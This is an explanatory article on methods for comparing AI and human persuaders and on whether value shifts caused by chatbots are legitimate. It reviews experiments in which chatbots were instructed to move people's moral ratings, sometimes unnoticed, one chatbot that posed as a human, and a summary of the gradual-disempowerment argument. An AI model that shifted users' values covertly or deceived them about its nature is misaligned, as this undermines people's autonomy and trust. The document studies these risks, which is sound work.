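# Comparing AI and human persuaders to judge whether a change in values is legitimate

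## Why compare AI persuaders with human ones

A source-matched comparison is a study that compares persuasion by AI with persuasion by people while holding something else fixed, such as the text, the task or the audience. Researchers run these studies mainly to learn how persuasive AI systems are, but the results may also bear on the moral question of whether a change in people's views caused by contact with AI is legitimate. Roughly, a change is legitimate if it came about in a way those people have no good reason to object to. One proposal is to judge the change against what human persuaders do.

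The AI systems are mostly chatbots, programs that use a large language model to reply to what a user types. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026. According to WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 49% of them had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one daily. Some people ask chatbots political questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to work out which candidates best represented his values. ChatGPT did not tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot may still select material that pushes a user further in the direction he already leaned, making him more confident without teaching him much.

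### A shift in opinion and a proposed check

Suppose a survey some years from now finds that support for assisted dying has risen ten points among heavy users of chatbots but has not changed among people who rarely use them. Someone would have to judge whether AI persuaded the heavy users fairly or whether they have lost control of their own culture.

The case is hypothetical, and the nearest real evidence is weaker and concerns politics. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, collected about 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum, covering the three months on either side of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the same months a year earlier. They scored the vocabulary of each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Compared with the year before,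 liberal-leaning users moved about 0.003 to the left after the launch and conservative-leaning users about 0.003 to the right. The shift is small on this scale, but Wang and colleagues call it substantial because it would move the median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. That is possible only if the comments' scores are very close together. A bigger problem is that the scores measure what people post, not what they believe. Wang and colleagues trace the shift to comments that ChatGPT probably wrote, which tended to echo the post they answered, and a person who pastes in such comments may not have changed their mind.

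In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give one reason to worry about a shift of this kind. They argue that humanity could lose its influence gradually, without machines suddenly seizing power. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human workers, voters, writers and audiences. As AI takes over more of that work, it weakens both deliberate controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the unplanned influence people have had simply by taking part. In culture, ideas could then spread and win out with less and less human involvement. On that view, the ten-point shift on assisted dying might be an early symptom. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two such gradual scenarios, including this one.

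The proposed check is to ask whether human persuaders would have produced the same shift. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, call persuasion "a key aspect of what it means to be human", and preachers, parents, columnists and friends have always influenced moral opinion. Societies have long experience of living with this influence and telling its decent forms from its nasty ones. If ordinary campaigners using ordinary arguments would have produced the same ten-point shift, the AI seems to have introduced nothing new.

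This comparison raises both a causal question and a moral one. The causal question is whether contact with AI produced the shift in values, and whether contact with humans would have produced the same shift. The moral question is whether the cause was acceptable. Experiments can help answer the causal question, but drawing a moral conclusion from their results requires a further premise. This premise, the parity argument, holds that a shift is legitimate if the same shift would have occurred through contact with humans and would have been legitimate.

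### Finding the cause

The imagined survey could not even show whether chatbots changed the heavy users' minds, because people who were already warming to assisted dying may have taken up chatbots more eagerly. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with opinions of AI, since a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether use shapes attitudes or earlier attitudes predict use. Heavy and light users may also differ politically before they use a chatbot. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found a persistent partisan gap in how much AI people say they use at work, based on data from the Gallup Workforce Panel. Researchers also cannot easily go back and see what the chatbots wrote. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that scholars will be unable to study afterwards how past answers affected voting, and it proposes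 putting questions to the models every day or week and keeping the replies.

People who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't. Experiments avoid this problem through **random assignment**, in which chance decides which participants talk to the persuader, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. The **control group** receives no persuasion on the topic. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some participants spent five minutes discussing environmental policy with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while the control group spent five minutes in the same interface debating whether cats or dogs are better. Any effect of chatting itself, or of answering the same questions twice, should appear in both groups.

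That study was also **preregistered**, meaning the researchers put their design and planned analysis on record before seeing the results. Without such a record, a team can measure ten outcomes, find that one moved, and present that one as what it had set out to study.

Most studies of political persuasion record opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, where 0 might mean complete opposition to a policy and 100 complete support. The attitude shift is the change in a person's rating. If the persuaded group in a hypothetical study moved from 50 to 58 while the control group moved from 50 to 51, seven points would be attributed to the persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which tested warnings about AI persuasion on 3,208 people, measures changes in attitude and belief on this scale.

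An estimate from a sample depends partly on chance, so researchers put a **confidence interval** around it. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. An estimate of seven points is informative if the interval runs from five to nine, but close to useless if it runs from −3 to 17.

**Equivalence tests** matter more for this subject than for most, because the check is whether two effects are the same. Suppose an AI persuader moves people by six points and a human persuader by five, and the interval around the one-point difference runs from −5 to +7. The difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. This doesn't show that AI and humans persuade equally well, since the data also fit an AI that is seven points stronger, with more than double the human effect. In an equivalence test, researchers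 name in advance a difference too small to matter, perhaps three points, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval (by convention a 90% one) falls within that bound in either direction. A small study will nearly always fail this test, even if the two effects are equal.

Even a flawless experiment shows only what a few minutes with a persuader can do to the people who took part, not what changed a population's values over several years. The experiments can make a causal explanation of the results from the survey of heavy users more or less believable, but they cannot confirm it.

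### Beliefs, attitudes and values

The hypothetical survey concerned a moral question, and the worry about culture concerns values, but experiments mostly measure something else. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, includes an example that helps distinguish beliefs, attitudes and values. Someone is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Thinking the site is only degraded scrubland is a **belief**, which a visit could show to be true or false. Being for or against the development is an **attitude**, an evaluation of one particular thing. Caring about the protection of nature is a **value**, which would apply equally to decisions about a dam, a diet or a vote.

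Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory of values most of this research uses, distinguishes values by their breadth from attitudes, which usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations. The value of honesty, for example, may be relevant at work, in sport, in politics or among friends (European Social Survey, 2023).

The difference between attitudes and values affects how to interpret a result. A person who learns that endangered species live in the forest may lower her support for the development by forty points because of values she already held. A large shift in attitude can therefore come from applying the same values to new information, and by itself it is weak evidence about whether a culture has drifted.

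Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes and beliefs rather than values. As *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out, they rarely measure behaviour either. Two recent studies come closer to measuring values.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 U.S. adults write advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before writing, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions mentioned no values and told them not to recommend anything. The control group read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then completed a standard questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how similar they were to people with various priorities. Rahman and colleagues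 subtracted each person's average rating, so the scores showed how much each value mattered to that person relative to their other values. Compared with the control group, those who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal concerns such as achievement and away from social ones. By the next dilemma, which they faced without AI, the difference had nearly disappeared.

So the study found a change in which values were uppermost at that moment. Rahman and colleagues distinguish this from a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years. Both groups read AI-written text, so the result isolates the effect of conversing, but it does not show whether a human conversation partner would have had the same effect.

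*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable effect in a much smaller sample. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of certain acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a 9-point scale. The researchers had instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency when the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. After five minutes, the high ratings had fallen on average from 7.5 to 7.1, and two weeks later they were 7.0. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings did not change when the same people talked with a chatbot about neutral topics.

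People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without persuasion. This chatbot always pushed toward the middle, so some of the change may not be due to the chatbot. The neutral chats only partly control for this because they mix high and low first ratings, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. Also, despite the paper's title, a rating of one manager's conduct is closer to what Schwartz calls an attitude than to a value.

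Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But their experiment had no human persuaders, and conforming to a group's opinion is different from spending five minutes in an argument against one's own. The gap between two weeks and three days could come from the AI, the arguing, the topics or the participants. To find out which, researchers would have to test human and AI persuaders on the same task with the same kind of audience.

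### Whether the cause was acceptable

If a study found that AI and human persuaders had equal effects, it would still be unclear whether the AI had changed people's values legitimately, because people persuade each other in bad ways as well as good ones. Two human canvassers may each move a voter by five points, one by inventing crime figures and the other by quoting real ones.

Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. A change in behaviour is not enough, and neither is deferring to someone else's advice. Their standard doesn't depend on whether a human could have had the same effect. It is one of several, and accounts of manipulation differ over what makes influence wrongful, but it shows that one can assess a change in values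 without comparing persuaders.

Asking people whether they felt manipulated would be simpler than comparing AI and human persuaders, but their answers are hard to interpret. In a U.S. poll that Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril*, 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. Yet someone can feel manipulated by a fair argument he disliked, or be persuaded by a dishonest one without feeling manipulated. Participants in the study by Teng and colleagues rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that the influence went unnoticed, which is plausible, although those ratings don't directly measure whether participants thought the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that participants' opinions of the AI did not predict whose priorities had changed.

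## What can be matched: the label, the text, the persuader or the channel

"The same shift would have happened with humans" can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot persuades a nurse to support assisted dying. Someone defending the chatbot might mean that the same words would have persuaded her just as well if she had believed a person wrote them. They might mean that a human campaigner could have persuaded her. Or they might mean that she would have changed her mind this year even if chatbots had never existed. These claims need different evidence, and an experiment that supports one may provide no evidence about the others.

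### Four comparisons

In a **label comparison**, everyone reads the same text, but researchers tell a random half that an AI wrote it and the other half that a person did. This is the simplest label-swap experiment, a study that varies the stated source but keeps the content or the chatbot the same. If both groups' views shift equally, there is no source effect, meaning that who people believed wrote the text made no difference. For Maria, that result would support the claim that these words would have moved her as much under a human name, but it would not show that any human would have written them.

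In a **text comparison**, people read either an AI's text or a human's text for the same position, without learning who wrote it. The label therefore can't affect them, and any difference in persuasion must come from the writing. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared political messages by OpenAI's GPT-4 with messages by human persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 people. A tie in a text comparison supports the claim that a human writer with the same brief would have moved readers about as much. A tie with a professional speechwriter is stronger evidence of the AI's skill than a tie with a bored survey participant, but weaker evidence that someone's neighbour could have done the same.

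Authorship can also be mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, mentions a study in which people picked the most persuasive AI draft to show to others. The people who picked the draft deserve some of the credit for it.

In a **persuader comparison**, an AI and a person each argue live for the same position, coming up with their own arguments. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared humans with language models in Hebrew on Telegram, both in fixed messages and in live conversation, on questions such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. A tie in live conversation would support the claim that a person who had argued with Maria for the same ten minutes would have persuaded her as well. A text comparison can't settle this, because writing a good paragraph and answering objections may be different skills. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites one large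 experiment in which conversation was substantially more persuasive than fixed messages, and another in which fixed paragraphs worked just as well.

A **channel comparison** compares what people encountered through AI with what they would have encountered without it, taking into account how many people each actually reaches. The other comparisons all assume that the human message arrives. If Maria works nights, ignores leaflets and has no friends who care about assisted dying, a campaigner's skill makes no difference because the message never reaches her. Only a channel comparison can support the claim that public opinion would have changed without AI.

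One experiment can contain more than one of these comparisons. In the first study of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), one group watched a three-minute video of a real person explaining their pro-immigrant position, and a placebo group watched a video on an unrelated topic. Two more groups chatted with a pro-immigrant chatbot, which introduced itself to one group as another human participant and to the other as an AI. The difference between the two chatbot groups isolates the effect of the label. The difference between either chatbot group and the human-video group combines the effects of the speaker, the words, the medium and the chance to answer back. In a design like this, the claim that "the AI did as well as the human" could refer to either kind of comparison.

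### Conversations have no text to relabel

Researchers can print the same essay under two names, but they can't do this with a live conversation, because each reply depends on what the participant has typed so far. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 spent three rounds arguing with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Its replies used material specific to each person, so nobody could have written them in advance. Belief in the theories fell by about 21%, and the drop persisted weeks later.

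Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) separates the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation from the effect of the conversation that follows. Without further assumptions, random assignment identifies only the first. In the paper's example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the "incivil" condition of a chatbot study. They will probably have very different conversations, and whatever makes the conversations differ may also affect how easily each person changes their mind. If the nastiest exchanges went with the largest shifts, the nastiness might have caused them, or the sort of person who provokes nasty exchanges might be easier to persuade.

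One remedy is to relabel the chatbot instead of the text. Everyone talks to the same model with the same instructions, and researchers vary only what they tell participants about it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment of this kind, in which a debunking chatbot worked equally well whether participants thought it was an AI or a human expert.

But people who use the same chatbot can still have different conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which varied what 1,500 people learned about one chatbot, a conversation could run from two to six turns. The label may also change what people type. If Maria thinks she is talking to a person, she may be more polite or explain herself more carefully, and the chatbot will then reply differently. A relabelling experiment therefore measures the label's total effect, including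 any effect it has by changing the conversation. That is the right measure for asking whether this chatbot would have persuaded her equally well if she had taken it for a human, but it doesn't show whether the same words would have persuaded her equally well.

Participants also have to believe the label. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), a chatbot asked people to donate to a children's charity, and was introduced to some as a human and to others as a bot. People who were told it was human and believed it were the most likely to donate, while those who were told it was human but took it for a bot were the least likely. An average over everyone who saw the human label hides this difference. Comparing only the believers could bias the result, because belief was not randomly assigned and suspicious people may be less generous to begin with.

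The other remedy is to have a person speak the AI's words. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, call this combination of person and AI an **echoborg**. They adapted the method from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people repeat the words of someone hidden. When Milgram supplied the answers for 11- and 12-year-old children being interviewed by teachers, the teachers suspected nothing. Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden human with a chatbot. In two of their three experiments, a researcher in the next room listened through a concealed microphone and typed the participant's words into the chatbot. The researcher then read the chatbot's reply to a trained speaker, who heard it through an earpiece and repeated it aloud to the participant sitting opposite.

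In the last of the experiments, 41 people expected a ten-minute chat with another participant, but the replies came from one of three chatbots, Cleverbot, Mitsuku or Rose. Of the 21 who read the replies on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they had been talking to a computer program or robot, compared with only 3 of the 20 who heard the replies from a person. However, 15 of those 20 suspected that the speaker was acting or following a script. Those who heard the replies from a person also felt less comfortable, averaging 3.4 on a 10-point scale against 5.5 for those who read them. Mitsuku and Rose had recently won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the chatbot that comes closest to passing for human, but even the best chatbots of the time struggled to keep up a conversation. The speaker also took about four to six seconds on average to answer. A current language model with fast speech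 recognition would presumably converse much better and answer much faster.

The follow-up to this paper, Gillespie and Corti's *The Body That Speaks* (2016), describes an experiment on how often people try to clear up misunderstandings. People tried most often to clear them up when they faced a person they believed was speaking for herself, although a chatbot supplied the words throughout. This supports the worry about relabelling, because what people believed about the source changed what they said. Neither paper measures persuasion, though, and no persuasion study using echoborgs appears to have come out since.

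An echoborg study of persuasion might be worth running. The same speaker could repeat an AI's words to some participants and a hidden campaigner's words to others, with the same delay before each answer. The face, voice and stated source would then stay constant, so this would compare the persuaders more cleanly than two chat windows would. If researchers kept the AI as the source and told only half the participants about it, they would be comparing labels instead. Gillespie and Corti warn, however, that the speaker supplies the gestures, the gaze and some of the tone. A likeable speaker might therefore account for much of the persuasion. She also should not know whose words she is repeating, because she may perform them differently if she does.

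### From one conversation to a whole population

Even a perfect echoborg study would concern only people who have already sat down to talk. Getting from there to public opinion takes two more numbers:

**population shift = share reached × average shift on contact × share that lasts**

The share reached is the fraction of adults who encounter the persuasion. The average shift on contact is how far it moves them, compared with a control group. The share that lasts is the fraction of that shift that remains at a later date of interest, such as a year on. Label, text and persuader comparisons concern the average shift on contact, although a study that contacts its participants again can also give some evidence about the share that lasts.

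In an invented example, AI reaches 40% of adults and moves each of them 10 points toward supporting assisted dying, and 30% of that shift lasts. Average support among all adults rises by 0.40 × 10 × 0.30 = 1.2 points. A human campaign that produces the same shift per person, with the same share lasting, but reaches only 2% of adults raises average support by 0.02 × 10 × 0.30 = 0.06 points.

The AI in this example passes the label comparison because people move 10 points whether they think they are hearing from a machine or a person. It would also match the human in a persuader comparison. But with only the human campaign, opinion would have risen by 0.06 points instead of 1.2, so 95% of the shift would not have occurred.

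That figure assumes that people who use AI would otherwise have seen nothing on the subject except the campaign. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that half of the AI's audience would have searched the web and moved six points, with the same 30% lasting. Those searches alone would have produced a lasting shift of 0.20 × 6 × 0.30 = 0.36 points, so at least 30% of the AI's shift would have happened anyway. The answer depends heavily on what AI replaces, which no experiment with a single chatbot can show.

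The formula is also crude. It leaves out people who change their minds and then persuade their friends. Because it works with averages, it would show no shift if chatbots moved half the country five points one way and the other half five points the other way. It also gives the wrong answer if a chatbot's real users are easier or harder to persuade than the paid volunteers in an experiment.

AI does not always reach more people than human persuaders do. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* covers simulations of the cost-effectiveness of different persuasion methods and reports that traditional campaigning is, for now, easier to scale up than chatbot persuasion. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered U.S. voters, 15% of whom planned to get political information from chatbots. Voters who plan to ask a chatbot about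 politics may not change their minds because of its answers.

### Chatbots against internet search

For many people, the realistic alternative to asking a chatbot is using a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied how many people use chatbots for politics and what difference it makes in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

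Researchers surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, which the researchers estimated was up to 13% of eligible voters. When respondents picked their sources of political information from a list, only 9% chose chatbots, compared with 29% for internet search and 54% for television. The gap between 13% and 9% might be due to people who had asked a chatbot about politics but didn't think of it as a source.

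To measure the effect of contact, Luettgau and colleagues ran a separate trial with 1,147 people. They randomly assigned each person to use either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Participants researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), and the other two served as a control. Before and after the research, they rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, on a 7-point scale.

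After doing research with either chatbots or search, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, this improvement was 0.26, measured in the model's own units rather than points on the scale. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, and a model with no such difference fitted the data just as well.

The trial found no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not show that they are equal. The 95% interval around the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with chatbots having an advantage half as large as the benefit of doing research, or a disadvantage about a third of it. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference within 0.05 of zero would be negligible. They note that their interval contains this negligible range, but to show equivalence, the whole interval would have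 to fall inside the range.

The trial also measured attitudes, which are closer to Maria's case. After researching a topic, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, to a similar extent whether they used a chatbot or search. The search group suggests that much of this change would have happened without chatbots, at least among people who would have looked the topic up anyway. Without that group for comparison, someone might have blamed the change on left-leaning AI. The interval is wide here too, so a moderate extra effect from the chatbots remains possible.

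In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive made no detectable difference to what they believed. But the instruction may have had an effect that the trial missed. The persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random, so it may have pushed some people toward the truth and others away from it, and those effects could partly cancel on a measure of true against false beliefs.

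In terms of the formula, the survey estimates the chatbots' reach and the trial compares the shift on contact, but nobody measured later how much of the shift lasted. The trial also assigned everyone to do some research, whereas a person without a chatbot might not have done any. Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbot users finished faster, averaging about 18 minutes against 20. If that convenience leads people to look up things they otherwise wouldn't have, the right baseline for them is no research rather than search.

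Other comparisons between the two channels have been less favourable to AI. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, people who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more than people using Google News but were worse at recognising misinformation. Chatbots may be better suited to long-running policy debates than to fresh news, which might explain some of the disagreement with Luettgau's trial. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, from Science News Explores, describes experiments in which people who learned from a chatbot gained shallower knowledge than people who learned from web links, even when both contained identical facts.

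Equal knowledge would not guarantee equal attitudes. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which factually accurate history summaries written by AI still shifted readers' opinions.

The AI-free baseline is also disappearing. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that most search engines now include AI-written summaries in their results, and newer chatbots search the web themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, which summarises the study for the public, adds that chatbots change with every release and the pattern may change with them. Anyone repeating the trial today would have to switch off the summaries to keep the search group free of AI, and would then be comparing chatbots with a kind of search that fewer and fewer people use.

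## The same words under an AI name and a human name

Researchers can't recreate an internet without AI, but they can easily show people the same message under an AI name or a human name. They have run these label-swap experiments with policy arguments, moral advice and debates about conspiracy theories, and their results don't all agree.

### Policy arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written arguments on 1,601 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four of the arguments, against geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming) and drug imports, and in favour of paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for what users post. The researchers picked topics on which few people hold firm views, so that the arguments would have a persuasive effect that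 a label could change, and corrected the factual errors by hand. Each person read one argument. Some were told that it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and the rest were told nothing about its author. The 2025 preprint by Gallegos and colleagues adds that participants first chose a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to pick one of ten models or experts, though every number led to the same text.

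Support for the policy position rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval −2.89 to 0.80), and 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference is statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the argument was or how likely they were to share it.

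The paper's title is a bit stronger than the interval supports, because a loss of 2.89 points would be about 30% of the average shift. The researchers planned the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and the whole interval lies within three points of zero. Readers can therefore treat the two labels as equivalent if they are willing to ignore a difference of three points, but not if they set the limit at one point. Three points is a lot to ignore when the average shift is about ten, and Gallegos and colleagues note that small effects can matter across a large population.

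Even 30% may be too low. Everyone in the study read an argument, so there was no control group, and the final questionnaire reminded people of their first rating. If part of the 9.74 points came from answering the same question twice, the arguments' real effect was smaller, and 2.89 points would be a larger share of it.

The comparison also depends on people believing the labels. Gallegos and colleagues report that 92.0% did, with 94.6% believing the AI label and 89.3% the human one. (The preprint mistakenly gave 94.6% for both groups together.) But their check was lenient. It also passed anyone who hadn't wondered about the author before the researchers asked, and some of these people may not have thought about the label. When the researchers dropped the people who failed the check, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10, just short of significance.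 Dropping them also disturbs the random assignment, since it removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group.

Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. The researchers tested five characteristics and only age made a difference, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The name may have mattered so little because the arguments relied on experts. The prompt instructed GPT-4o to cite two expert sources and quote an expert in every argument. The one on drug imports, for example, quotes a director at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. A reader who trusts her has little reason to care who wrote the argument. Both labels also contained the word "expert", so the experiment can't show how people would react to a plain notice that an AI wrote something.

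Even an inaccurate text seems able to influence readers regardless of its author label. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

Gallegos and colleagues wanted to know what labelling laws would do, since the EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. They therefore prefer to compare labelled text with unlabelled text, because human writing would normally carry no label. But of the people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the text, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. The no-label group shows how readers respond when they aren't told who wrote the text. This helps predict the effect of a law, but is less useful for deciding whether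 the same words would have worked as well coming from a person. Live chat, the setting of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, may also differ from a paragraph on a screen.

### When the speaker is part of the evidence

In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, Alber, Askay and colleagues (2025) showed 500 people the same video. A synthetic voice told the story of the narrator's addiction to flavoured vapes, and the video ended with a call to stop selling flavoured tobacco. After the video, the researchers told some viewers that the narrator was an AI and others that it was a human. They told a third group that nobody knew which it was, and they told a fourth group nothing about the narrator's identity.

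On 5-point scales, people who thought the narrator was an AI rated the video's effectiveness at 3.51 and its credibility at 4.03. Those who thought it was human rated them at 3.75 and 4.20. Neither measure differed significantly across the four groups. But the speaker's average rating was lower when people thought it was an AI (3.25) than when they thought it was human (3.65).

This is weak evidence about persuasion. Alber and colleagues asked whether the video seemed persuasive, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings don't reliably indicate whether a message changes opinions. The label also came too late to affect how closely anyone listened.

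The story raises a further problem, because no AI has ever been addicted to vaping. A viewer who learns that the narrator is an AI has to decide whether the story is invented or a synthetic voice is reading a real person's experience. Changing the speaker can make a personal story false, even if the words stay the same, while an argument about drug imports is equally good under any author's name.

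Pictures are similar, since a photograph is evidence of an event only if someone was there to take it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If the chatbot that persuaded Maria, the nurse, had told her about watching its mother die in pain, the results on policy arguments would be a poor guide to how its name affected her, because the story could be true only if the chatbot had a mother.

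### Openness to an opposing view

Some research has found an advantage for the AI name, though on a different outcome. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people messages that contradicted their views. A supporter of vaccines, for instance, would read an argument against vaccines. The wording was the same whether readers thought a person or an AI had written it.

*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments. In the first two, people were more receptive to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI. In the third, they were more willing to share it and to look for more information, and in the fourth, they felt less animosity toward the other side. Tormala attributes these results to people seeing AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human opponent.

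These outcomes are different from a change in attitude, since a person can give an opposing argument a fair hearing and still reject it. Openness may matter more for the share of people a message reaches, because someone who would stop listening to a campaigner might keep reading a chatbot's answer and pass it on. Experiments like the one by Gallegos and colleagues can't detect this because they show the argument to every participant.

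It also isn't clear whether the extra openness is good. People often dismiss political opponents before considering what they said, and the AI name may reduce that prejudice. But Tormala told Walsh that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate". If people are equally open to an AI that is wrong, the AI name could help misinformation spread.

### Moral advice

Experiments on moral advice come closer to testing values than questions about drug imports do, although they too measure judgments about particular cases. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, which recommended the selfish option to some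 participants and the altruistic option to others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice. Some participants thought it came from ChatGPT, and the others thought it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy".

People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read the altruistic advice. This gap didn't differ significantly between advice attributed to ChatGPT and advice attributed to the philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6, against 51.1 for ChatGPT), but they didn't follow his advice noticeably more.

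This study is much less precise than the one on policy arguments. The estimated effect of the name on the gap was only about two points, but the reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −13 to +9. The advice could have been nearly twice as influential under one name as under the other, or only about a third as influential, and a study of this size might still not have detected the difference.

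In a second experiment, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues varied the adviser's track record instead of its name. Participants asked questions of "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one person asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then read sensible-looking advice, supposedly from the same AdviceAI, on a dilemma they had answered earlier. Participants who had received useless answers followed this advice about as much as the others did.

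In the third experiment, a bare recommendation persuaded people about as well as one with good reasons attached, and only absurd reasons seemed to put them off. This suggests that people were not simply ignoring the source and responding to the reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people do defer to the AI, one answer at a time, as long as the answer seems good enough. So even when swapping an AI name for a human one makes no difference, people may have accepted the answer without weighing the argument.

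*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an older experiment on the trolley problem, which asks whether one may sacrifice one person to save five. Advice for or against the sacrifice moved people almost as much under ChatGPT's name as under that of "a moral advisor". When the sacrifice meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, the moral advisor appeared to have more influence, and the difference was close to significance (p = 0.054). The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't afterwards identify both the advice and its source. Of those 767, 80% thought they would have made the same judgment without advice, but the judgments participants thought they would have made also differed according to the advice they had received.

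People often say they trust human moral advisers more than AI ones, but what they say about trust is a poor guide to who influences them. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies of 2,604 people that found a clear aversion to AI advisers. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, who also trusted human advisers more but still tended to adjust their judgments toward an AI's advice.

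A poster by McElfresh, Conitzer and colleagues offers some evidence on the other side. Participants received a random assessment of their own moral priorities before deciding which patients should get a kidney. The assessment influenced their choices more when it was attributed to "expert psychologists" than to "AI". But an undated poster is weak evidence, and the psychologists' title may have mattered more than their being human.

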